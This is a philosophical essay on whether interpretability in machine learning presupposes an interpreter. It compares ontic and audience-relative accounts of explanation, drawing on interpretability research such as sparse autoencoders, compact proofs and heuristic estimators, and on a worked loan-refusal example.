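# Does interpretability presuppose an interpreter? Explanation and understanding in machine learning

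## Interpretability, explanation and the interpreter

In machine learning, an interpretable model is one that someone can understand well enough to see why it produces its outputs. Engineers build a modern model by writing a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Interpretability research tries to explain how the resulting model works, because nobody writes down the rule it uses to sort X-rays or continue a sentence.

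"Interpretable" is grammatically similar to "soluble" and "legible". Sugar is soluble in water but not in oil, and a page of Cyrillic handwriting is legible to some people but not to others. Both adjectives leave out the solvent or the reader, which speakers mostly fill in without noticing. If "interpretable" works the same way, the claim that a model is interpretable has no definite content until someone specifies who or what will interpret it and what that interpreter must be able to do.

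This question has no settled name, although philosophers have come close to asking it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe opacity in a broad sense as a disposition to resist understanding. Something can have a disposition without ever showing it, as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never leaves the jar. Similarly, a model could be interpretable even if nobody has ever interpreted it, because interpretability depends on a possible interpreter rather than an actual one.

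Here, an explanation is an answer to why a model behaves as it does. An interpreter is the person, group or other AI system that receives the explanation and is supposed to understand or use it. The interpreter's competence is the concepts, skills, memory and computing power it needs to use the explanation correctly.

### Definitions that mention a human

Kodratoff was already calling interpretability an ill-defined concept in 1994, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019). The definitions that later authors cite most come from 2016 and 2017, and each refers to a person or an observer.

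Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that the term "interpretability" had "no formal technical meaning" and that papers used it for several different things. Lipton called the strictest of these simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, and guessed that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. By this definition, no type of model is inherently interpretable, because a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough terms, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton limited the person's time but did not say how much mathematics they know or whether they know what the inputs stand for.

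*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The definition doesn't mention the human's expertise or available time, but the paper includes both in its hypotheses for experiments to test. For example, a clinician with the expertise to group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions can take in as one "cognitive chunk" what another reader has to take in as two.

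In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) borrows Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". "Observer" is broader than "human", and Miller pays more attention than most to what observers can't do. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone does not necessarily explain anything, because for most AI models a lay user could not follow the chain however it was presented. Yet the definition does not account for the observer's abilities.

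Some later definitions add an adjective to describe the interpreter. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a version on which a "well-informed person" could consistently predict the model's outputs, though it is unclear what the person must be well informed about. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, ties interpretability to "a given person", whom Leblanc calls the judge. A few recent definitions include the user as an explicit term, such as the one by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still found no consensus on exact definitions, only a shared fuzzy notion.

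Leaving the interpreter unspecified can be reasonable. When the model is a decision tree with five branches, "a human" is specific enough, since nearly any adult who can read can follow it. The phrase is too vague for models that some readers can follow and others can't.

### What there is to interpret

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer contains many units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and they change with the input. Someone who has the network's files can see all of these numbers. But Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists can know all the parameters, such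 as the weights, and still not understand the network, because they cannot easily map the activity of so many interacting neurons to features that people recognise in the data.

Feature attribution, one response, gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Leblanc, following Rudin and colleagues, compares this to an estate agent who says that the price of a house depends on the roof and the backyard but doesn't say how. A worse problem appears in a test Leblanc reproduces with two models trained on handwritten digits, one with the correct labels and one with random labels. Their saliency maps look alike, although the second model had nothing about digits to learn. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test that involves no human.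 The scores must predict, within a fixed tolerance and before the altered model is run, how far masking a word or changing an internal variable will shift the output.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might run thousands of sentences through a language model, record the activations at one layer, label each sentence as past or present tense, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it. Probing is older than mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by the internal parts and steps that cause its outputs, though *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often count probing among its methods. Companies also use probes. Goodfire,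 an interpretability firm, lists a 2025 project with Rakuten that put them into production to detect personal data.

Mechanistic work usually has two steps, which Anthropic (2025) describes as finding features, the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then finding the circuits through which they interact. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* gives the example of a circuit in a vision model that combines features for windows, a car body and wheels to detect cars. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one thing. This step may matter less than people thought, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,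 found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (one of its two main kinds of layer) are already as sparse a set of building blocks as the autoencoders' entries. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant. Both methods produce a list of numbered items, and a person or another model still has to look at the inputs that activate each item and label it, for example as "wheels".

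### Faithful and intelligible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it. It is intelligible to a given interpreter if that interpreter can follow and use it. A printout of every weight is completely faithful, but no person could do much with it. A saliency map from the model trained on random labels misrepresents what the model learned, even though the map is easy to understand.

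How closely an explanation must match the model is open to dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish agreement in outputs from agreement in intermediate steps, and want the latter. Leblanc quotes a well-known argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. This argument is too quick, because two descriptions can agree on every output and still read very differently.

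### One rule, two forms

The rule y = 3a + 2b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99, can be written as that formula or as a table of 10,000 rows that lists y for each pair of inputs. Suppose we ask three readers what y is when a = 2 and b = 0, and which a gives y = 10 when b = 0.

| Reader | With the formula | With the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows algebra | 6. Solves 3a = 10, gets a = 10/3, so no whole number works | 6, after finding the row. Goes through the 100 rows with b = 0 and finds no 10 |
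| Can only look things up | No answer to either question | 6, after finding the row. The same search, the same "none" |
| Program that evaluates expressions but cannot rearrange them | 6. Tries all 100 values of a and finds none | 6. The same search, almost instantly |

The formula and the table carry the same information on the listed inputs, but a reader who can only look things up can use only the table. A reader who knows algebra is better off with the formula, because she can work out why there is no such row (10 is not a multiple of 3) and what would happen if a could be a fraction. She can't learn the latter from the table, since infinitely many rules agree with all 10,000 rows and disagree at a = 10/3. Describing the interpreter as "a program" is no more specific than describing it as "a human", since the program would also get 10/3 if it had an equation solver.

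For people, the formula is mostly the better explanation, and a reader without algebra is deficient. But a table of values can be better than the formula even for a very capable reader. Programmers often store precomputed values because a machine can look up an answer faster than it can calculate one.

Cognitive scientists have known the general point for decades. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences that were informationally equivalent to them, and observed that a diagram typically displays things which a reader of the sentences has to compute, sometimes at great cost. Size makes the difference brutal. A third input with the same range would add one term to the formula and take the table to a million rows. Barbiero and colleagues consider an image of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels, for which a complete table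 needs 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 10<sup>30</sup>. (They put this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong by some fifty orders of magnitude, but nobody is going to read 10<sup>30</sup> rows either.)

The two questions match two tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed for experiments with people. In forward simulation, the participant gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant must say what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Success at forward simulation is usually called simulatability, the degree to which an interpreter, given an explanation, can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. This sense is looser than Lipton's because the interpreter may use any method to reach the answer. Simulatability also depends on the reader as well as the formula, since it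 is perfect for one reader in the table above and zero for another.

### Three claims

People who say that interpretability depends on the interpreter may mean any of the following, and the claims get stronger down the list.

1. Explanations suit some audiences better than others.
2. "Interpretable" has no definite meaning until someone specifies an interpreter.
3. Nothing is an explanation unless a competent subject could understand it.

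Almost everyone accepts that audiences differ. Mittelstadt distinguishes developers, professionals who work alongside a system, and the people its outputs affect. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an infection, which one might explain to the doctor by the patient's medical condition and to the patient by her habits. Someone who thinks interpretability belongs to the model alone can accept all this and hold that only the presentation changes with the audience.

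Disagreement begins with the claim about what "interpretable" means. One reply is that the word has a default interpreter. People who call a substance soluble usually mean in water, and machine-learning researchers who call a model interpretable usually mean to an educated adult. That default seems fine for small decision trees, but it doesn't help much with a network whose circuits only three specialists can follow. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives a bolder reply, that interpretability is "primarily a feature of the *form* of the model". Form does matter, since sugar dissolves in water because of how its molecules are built, and the formula suits the algebraist because of how it is built. But the formula's form is also why a reader who can only look things up cannot follow it, so form alone does not settle whether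 to call the formula interpretable.

Interpretability can presuppose an interpreter without being a matter of taste. Leblanc calls it an opinion because it depends on the judge, but solubility depends on the solvent and the temperature, and chemists still measure it. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This can be measured as an ordinary error rate for a specified group of users.

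The last claim is about explanation itself, and one can reject it while accepting that "interpretable" needs an interpreter. The table with 10<sup>30</sup> rows or the full list of weights might then explain an output even though nobody could use the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean towards this view when they treat a network's internal mechanisms as implicit explanations that researchers can extract. On Miller's account, by contrast, a display of causes that the audience cannot read may not be an explanation.

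The strength of the claim depends on how we read "could". If the competent subject may be an imagined reader with unlimited memory and patience, then the weights and the giant table both count as interpretable, and the claim excludes almost nothing. It also stops supporting the claim about meaning, because nobody has to specify a subject when any possible one will do. If the subject has to be a human with roughly the abilities people have now, the claim excludes a lot, possibly including the true account of how some networks work.

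## The view that an explanation is a fact about the model

Calling an account of a network "true" suggests that it does not need a reader. Sailors with scurvy lacked vitamin C centuries before anyone had the concept of a vitamin, and it is natural to say that the explanation of their illness existed all along and doctors eventually found it. A neural network seems an even clearer case, because its files specify every step from input to output, and those steps would be the same if nobody ever opened the files.

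Philosophers call this the ontic account of explanation. The mechanism that produced an event explains it, and a textbook only reports the explanation. Wesley Salmon developed a causal version in 1984, in which explaining something means showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world. Carl Craver later wrote that explanations in the ontic sense "just are", and that it makes no sense to ask whether they are right or wrong, good or bad (quoted in Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020, *What is Interpretability?*).

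On the rival epistemic account, an explanation is a description that makes something understandable or predictable to someone. It may contain idealisations, such as frictionless planes, that don't correspond to anything real. An epistemic theorist would say that scurvy in 1700 had a cause but no explanation.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "explanation", since both sides agree on what vitamin C does. They also mostly agree that a false story is a bad explanation even if everyone finds it satisfying. They disagree about whether a true account that nobody can follow is an explanation. The ontic theorist thinks it is, and that the failure is in our understanding.

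The best argument for the ontic side is that researchers can be wrong about a network. If two of them disagree about how it adds numbers, they can change an internal value, see how the output changes, and find out that one of them was wrong, regardless of which explanation an audience prefers.

### The ur-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this view in detail for neural networks, starting from generalisation. A network that does well on inputs it never saw in training must have picked up some regularity that the old and new inputs share. A regularity is whatever allows a shorter description than a full list of cases, so the network must contain some structure beyond stored answers. (They accept that parts of a network may just memorise, or rely on faulty rules of thumb.) This structure computes the output through intermediate results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the idealised explanation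 of the model's behaviour in terms of that structure its ur-explanation, from the German prefix for "original". Researchers try to extract this explanation, which exists whether or not they succeed.

The ur-explanation consists of computations over representations, so it requires a test for when activations represent something. The test uses three conditions from Harding. For activations to represent past tense, for example, they must carry information about tense that a probe could read. The model must also use that information, so it should do worse at its task when researchers remove it. Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent tense. If researchers patch activations from a past-tense sentence into the model as it processes a present-tense one, the model should become more likely to treat the present-tense sentence as past.

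Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which says that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They first apply it to networks, arguing that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their internal structure did not roughly match structure in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and holds up when the researcher intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

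They therefore call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, on a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only the same outputs. For example, one can compute y = 3a + 2b by tripling a, doubling b and adding the results, or by adding a and b, doubling the sum and adding a again. For a = 2 and b = 5, both methods output 16, but the first gives the intermediate values 6 and 10, and the second gives 7 and 14. If the network computes 7 and 14 along the way, an explanation that describes the first method is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

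No unit in the network is labelled "a + b". The 7 may be spread over hundreds of activations, and someone has to supply a function that translates them into the variables of the explanation. Deciding how much freedom to allow in that translation is a serious problem for work on causal abstraction, and therefore for the definition too.

A trace of all the multiplications and additions that the network performs on an input, much like the printout of every weight, also satisfies the definition trivially. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this trace is a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers want a faithful explanation that is also short and in useful terms, and calling terms useful implies that someone uses them.

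### "Valid" and "best"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions.

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself. A chatbot also has a sampling method, and perhaps tools and several models, and an explanation of the whole package is system-level.
- It is ontic: the entities in it are real. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a causal story, but there is no aether.
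- It is causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real atoms and leaves out the steps.
- It is falsifiable: some test could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" in a weaker sense than Craver does in his remark. Craver takes the explanation to be the mechanism itself, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count a written explanation as ontic, as long as the things it mentions exist.

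None of the four conditions refers to a reader, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that which explanation is *best* depends on the interpreter. The choice is value-laden, because someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. It is also theory-laden, because it depends on the concepts and expectations the interpreter starts with.

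Their example of theory-ladenness is the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one assumes that the network's features are linear and that few are active at a time, even though the researcher gives the method no labels and lets it find the dictionary. Choosing between common designs adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Researchers can't avoid such assumptions by finding a neutral method, because no algorithm can, in general, separate out the underlying factors without some assumption about the structure of the data. People choose the assumptions partly because they expect them to be true of the network and partly because the results are easier for humans to read.

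Can "valid" stay absolute while "best" is relative? For the interpreter's aims, I think the answer is fairly clearly yes.

Suppose one explanation predicts a network's activations to within 10 per cent, and another, fifty times as long, predicts them to within 1 per cent. How closely each one matches is a fact about the explanation and the network, but whether 10 per cent is close enough depends on what someone wants to do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Once someone has fixed the tolerance, the measure and the inputs, whether an explanation is faithful no longer depends on the reader.

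Concepts raise more problems for this view. Suppose that two autoencoders with different assumptions produce two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well and pass the same interventions. It is then unclear which entries are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that at most one dictionary matches the ur-explanation, and that a researcher's theory only affects which one she finds. That keeps validity absolute, but it requires the ur-explanation to be unique. They conclude that it is from the no-miracles argument, but that argument doesn't seem to establish uniqueness. A theory's success is evidence that it has got something right, but another theory could still get it right in different terms, as when physicists describe the same pendulum by forces or by energies. It seems safer to say that a network may have several valid explanations. Explanations could still be valid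 in that case, though it would be harder to speak of *the* explanation inside the model.

The condition that forbids gaps also implicitly depends on a reader. Any mechanistic explanation stops at some level, and Erasmus and colleagues cite the view that it stops at whatever level a discipline accepts as fundamental. For a network, they stop at nodes and layers and leave out the electronics, which an engineer who suspected a faulty chip would call a gap.

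### Explainable however complex

Erasmus and colleagues also hold that explanations don't depend on being understood, but they reject the strong ontic account. That account would make networks explainable merely because they exist, which is not what people who call for explainable AI want. Erasmus and colleagues use "explanation" to mean something a scientist can write down. It counts as an explanation because it maps accurately onto the world, whether or not it produces understanding.

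They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. The network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in a clinic. The oldest account, which Hempel and Oppenheim published in 1948, defines an explanation as a sound deduction with at least one law among its premises. For a single scan, the premises would be the pixel values, the architecture, all the weights, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The conclusion would be that the network classifies the scan as dense. A second account explains the network's accuracy statistically, by its training. The remaining two are causal, and list the nodes, the layers and the signals between them.

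Complexity does not undo any of this, according to what they call the indefeasibility thesis. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from twenty smaller laws that together entail that law. The longer deduction is harder to read but just as valid. Complexity can hinder understanding, but understanding depends partly on the person, so Sally may understand an explanation that John does not.

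Interpretation is then a further step that turns one explanation into a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace |x| with x, which is a local interpretation because it covers fewer cases. One can also approximate the network with a decision tree, although trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Or one can replace an explanation with an exactly equivalent one in a more familiar form. For example, a reader who doesn't know algebra understands a table more easily than a formula.

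The division clears up a confusion, because someone who has a correct explanation but can't understand it needs different help from someone whose explanation is false. But it also moves the need for an interpreter from "explainable" to "interpretable", which now requires one by definition, because an explanation is always more understandable *to someone*. Erasmus and colleagues more or less say this. Their framework applies only after one has decided what makes explanations understandable, and they ask for conversions that are "user-relative".

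The view also makes it very easy for a model to count as explainable. If a hospital asked why the system had called a scan dense, the vendor could send millions of weights and a deduction, and the hospital could not complain that it had no explanation. Erasmus and colleagues accept this kind of result. They even allow that an explanation of why salt dissolves is still an explanation, though a much worse one, if someone adds the irrelevant premise that hexed salt dissolves.

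Their argument against requiring understanding is that nobody can understand a thing without having an explanation of it, but people can have an explanation and still not understand. This shows that John can have an explanation he doesn't grasp. But Sally might grasp it, so the argument doesn't establish that there are explanations nobody could grasp. Someone who thinks that every explanation needs a *possible* competent subject can agree with all of it.

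### Explanations for a machine to check

One of their examples of an explanation that needs interpretation is a deduction too long to hold in mind, such as Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem, in which a computer checked every step. If a machine could do the same for explanations of networks, it could test whether an explanation is faithful, regardless of whether any human finds it intelligible.

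Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models). Each model is given four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers first found that a model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives to a number smaller by one, and copies whichever number it attends to most. They turned this account into programs that take a model's weights and return a figure for its accuracy, with a proof that the true accuracy is at least that high. The programs treat any part of the model that the account leaves unexplained as if it behaved as badly as it could.

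| Proof strategy | Understanding it uses | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | None: runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model splits into three separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number, and which parts barely vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick based on which parts barely vary | The rest of the account | 2 million | 34.9% |

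Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, though, knowing which parts of the model barely vary doubled the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs that replace one part of the model with a simplified version. The closer that part was to the simplified version, the better the guarantee tended to be, even for proofs of the same length. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

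This grading works without a person reading anything, which supports the view that faithfulness is a fact about the model. But brute force gives the best guarantee with no understanding at all, so with unlimited computing power nobody would need the other proofs. An explanation improves the result only because the checker's computing power is limited, so the grading still assumes a reader who can perform only a limited number of operations.

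The experiment also has a less philosophical problem. When the researchers simplified several matrices at once, each error was small, but the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. In fact, the errors mostly didn't build up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason for this, and they suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

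The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, works on arguments of this kind. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Unlike a proof, such an argument yields an estimate that a further argument can overturn. They hoped that it might still capture why a statement is true. This hope reflects a conviction close to the ontic view. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates this for circuits as the claim that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why.

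The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says explicitly that its explanations are meant for an algorithm rather than for people, so an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans. The algorithm uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output, such as how often it does something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to estimate the overall probability. An algorithm given the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

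The centre conjectures that every architecture has an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling in the same time, provided it is given a suitable explanation of the weights. According to this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, such an explanation exists for every setting of the weights and is not much longer than the weights themselves. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that its estimates never rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator that started from 0 and has no other information uses 1 for the hundred inputs it has checked and keeps its estimate for the rest at 0.

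In a first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the average and the estimator could repeat it. To prevent this, the centre now requires the estimator to answer a question chosen at random from a large family, so a single memorised answer is no use. This requirement is very close to simulatability, with a machine in place of the human. The conjecture also fixes the estimator first, and the explanation only has to work for that estimator, so even here an explanation is relative to a reader.

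If an interpreter is whatever receives an explanation and uses it, the estimators described in the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* are better candidates than proof checkers. The *Research update* likens the two because both take in a formal expression and arguments about it, but they use the arguments differently. A checker accepts or rejects a proof, and someone can be certain that a statement is true without learning why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers design to convince the listener and reveal nothing else. An estimator uses the explanation to answer new questions, and the centre allows it to accept some claims without checking them. Checking a proof also doesn't make it explain more. The brute-force proof is as certain as the others, but it shows only that the model usually gets the right answer.

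*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its method summarises the distribution of the inputs by its mean, its covariances and higher-order statistics of the same family, then calculates how each layer changes them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The paper also proves that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, at least when the units apply polynomial functions.

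This is a strong result, but it concerns networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain, and the explanation given for this case in *Competing with sampling* is empty. The result shows that a machine can deduce a network's average behaviour without sampling it, but it doesn't yet show whether trained networks have the kind of explanation conjectured. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve these methods, notes that they break down as networks get deeper and calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard". One of the centre's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that they have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

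The same essay raises a difficulty for the view that the explanation is in the model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the code than from running it. A neural network scrambled this way would still compute its outputs step by step, and under the layer-by-layer definition a faithful explanation would have to follow the scrambled steps. The original algorithm, which is what anyone would want to know, would not match the activations. The centre hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as it forms during training. The explanation would then be a fact about how the model was trained, and someone with only the finished weights might have no practical way to recover it.

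## The view that interpretability is relative to an audience

The same scrambled program is opaque to someone who has only the finished code, but not to the engineer who scrambled it and kept the original. People who think interpretability is relative to an audience believe it always depends on the interpreter in this way. For them, "this model is interpretable" is short for "this interpreter can understand this model well enough for this purpose".

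The best-known source of this idea is Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science who argued in 1980 that whether something explains an event depends on what the person asking wants to know.

### One refusal, several questions

Van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and pointed out that the same words can express different questions. Räz (2024) illustrates this in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* with "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", the answer has to mention the other food, for example that there was pie but Adam was on a diet.

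On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is the fact to explain. The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives the person asking has in mind. The relevance relation fixes what sort of reason counts as an answer. A full answer has the form "this, rather than those, because of A", where A is true and relevant in the required way.

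Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income and 5 points for every year in their current job, and subtracts 3 points for every €1,000 of debt. It lends to anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant earns €30,000, has been in her job for two years and owes €10,000. She scores 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, so the bank turns her down. If she asks why, the refusal is the topic of her question, but she could mean the question in several ways.

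| Her question | What she compares | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did you refuse me rather than lend to me? | Her result and the one she wanted | She was 10 points short. An income of €35,000 would have been enough |
| Why me and not my neighbour? | Her application and that of a neighbour with the same income and years in the job, who owes €5,000 and scores 55 | Her debts |
| Why now and not last year? | This year's refusal and last year's approval, on the same figures | The bank raised the threshold from 40 to 50 |

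All these answers are true of the same bank's refusal, but someone who wanted one of them would learn little from another. The question about last year compares two versions of the system rather than two applicants. Räz argues that contrasts between models or between sets of training data matter too, not only contrasts between inputs.

The relevance relation narrows the possible answers further. If the applicant plans to try again, she needs a reason she can act on. A regulator who suspects discrimination wants to know whether any factor is a proxy for ethnicity or sex. An economist might ask why debt takes so many points off the score, and the answer would be about past borrowers who defaulted, who don't appear in the formula.

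Räz doubts that every explanation needs a contrast, and the case of a simple formula seems to support him. The bank could show the applicant its whole scoring rule, and if she can do arithmetic, she could work out the first two answers herself. But nobody can present a whole network with millions of weights in a form that a person can use, so someone has to decide what to leave out. It is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of the question.

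Even a true answer to the right question can mislead. "You would have got the loan with an income of €35,000" is a counterfactual explanation, a kind that researchers often propose for refused applicants. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that an applicant who sets out to follow such advice assumes it will still hold if other facts about her change in the meantime, for instance if she is two years older by the time she gets the raise. This assumption does no harm with the bank's formula, since two more years in the job would earn her the missing 10 points anyway. But with a complicated model, advice that was correct on the day of the refusal may no longer be true when she gets the raise.

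### Opaque to whom, and when

Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, defined opacity relative to an agent and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a time if the agent does not then know all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A network can therefore stop being opaque to a researcher who learns more about it, even if none of its weights change.

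The definition doesn't specify which elements are "epistemically relevant." Carlos Zednik, who applied it to AI in 2021, answered that this depends on the person's role. A developer who has to repair a network needs to know how it computes its outputs and where to intervene in it. Someone subject to an automated decision mostly needs to know why the facts about her led to that result. A technique can therefore meet the developer's need without meeting hers.

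The model's inner workings can still matter to an applicant who isn't curious about them. Räz distinguishes what a person wants explained from what explains it. An applicant may want to know why she was refused without caring about layers or training. But the true explanation might be that the bank trained its model on records with hardly any borrowers under 25, and nobody could find that out by testing the model from outside.

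The philosopher Will Fleisher defines interpretability and explainability relative to an audience. A model is interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if she can understand it to a sufficient degree. It is explainable to her if it comes with a method whose output puts her in a position to understand why the system made its decision. On his account, someone understands a decision if she accepts an explanation of it and is able to use the causal information in that explanation.

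Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that alters an input many times, records the model's responses, and fits a simple linear formula to them. In a well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. The formula isn't what the network computes, and its outputs don't always match the network's. Still, anyone who has seen the result can predict that the classifier will do badly with a wolf on grass. Fleisher compares such formulas to idealised scientific models, which give people real understanding although parts of them are false. That seems right for a user deciding whether to trust the classifier, but an engineer who has to find the weights responsible would need more. The phrase "to a sufficient degree" fits both cases.

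The definition also brings together several complaints about black boxes. A company may keep its code secret, the public may lack the training to read it, or the model may be too complex even for the people who built it. In each case somebody cannot understand the model, but the remedy is different. Publishing the code helps with secrecy, but it doesn't help developers who cannot understand their own model, because they already have the code.

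### What the recipient already believes

Two people with the same skills and purpose may still need different explanations, because one knows something the other doesn't. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) formalizes this. In its scheme, the addressee has her own model of how the system behaves and beliefs about the situation. She needs an explanation when she can't use these to account for an event. An explanation is whatever justifies the event for her once she adds it to her beliefs.

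Suppose our applicant knows the bank's formula but thinks she owes €5,000, because she paid off a credit card last month. By her calculation she has 55 points, so the refusal makes no sense to her. Telling her "Our records show debts of €10,000" would fully explain it to her, but would explain nothing to the clerk, who can already see that figure in her file.

Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a definition of a good explanation must also consider how strongly the listener already believes each fact that could be cited. A purely counterfactual account has trouble choosing between the applicant's income, her years in the job and her debts, since a large enough change in any of them would have reversed the decision. Once her beliefs are considered, the debts are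 the best fact to cite, because they are the only figure she had wrong. Mahon and colleagues also ask why the outputs of language models are so hard to explain well. This may be partly because a faithful explanation of a chatbot's sentence would cite facts about activations, and most listeners have no prior beliefs about those.

The person who gives the explanation has assumptions too. *GFGE* (2026) describes an analyst who interprets the evidence through one framework and a recipient who interprets the analyst's account through another. A data scientist who writes that debt was "the most important feature" may mean that debt varied most across applicants, while a rejected applicant takes it to mean that her own debts led to her rejection.

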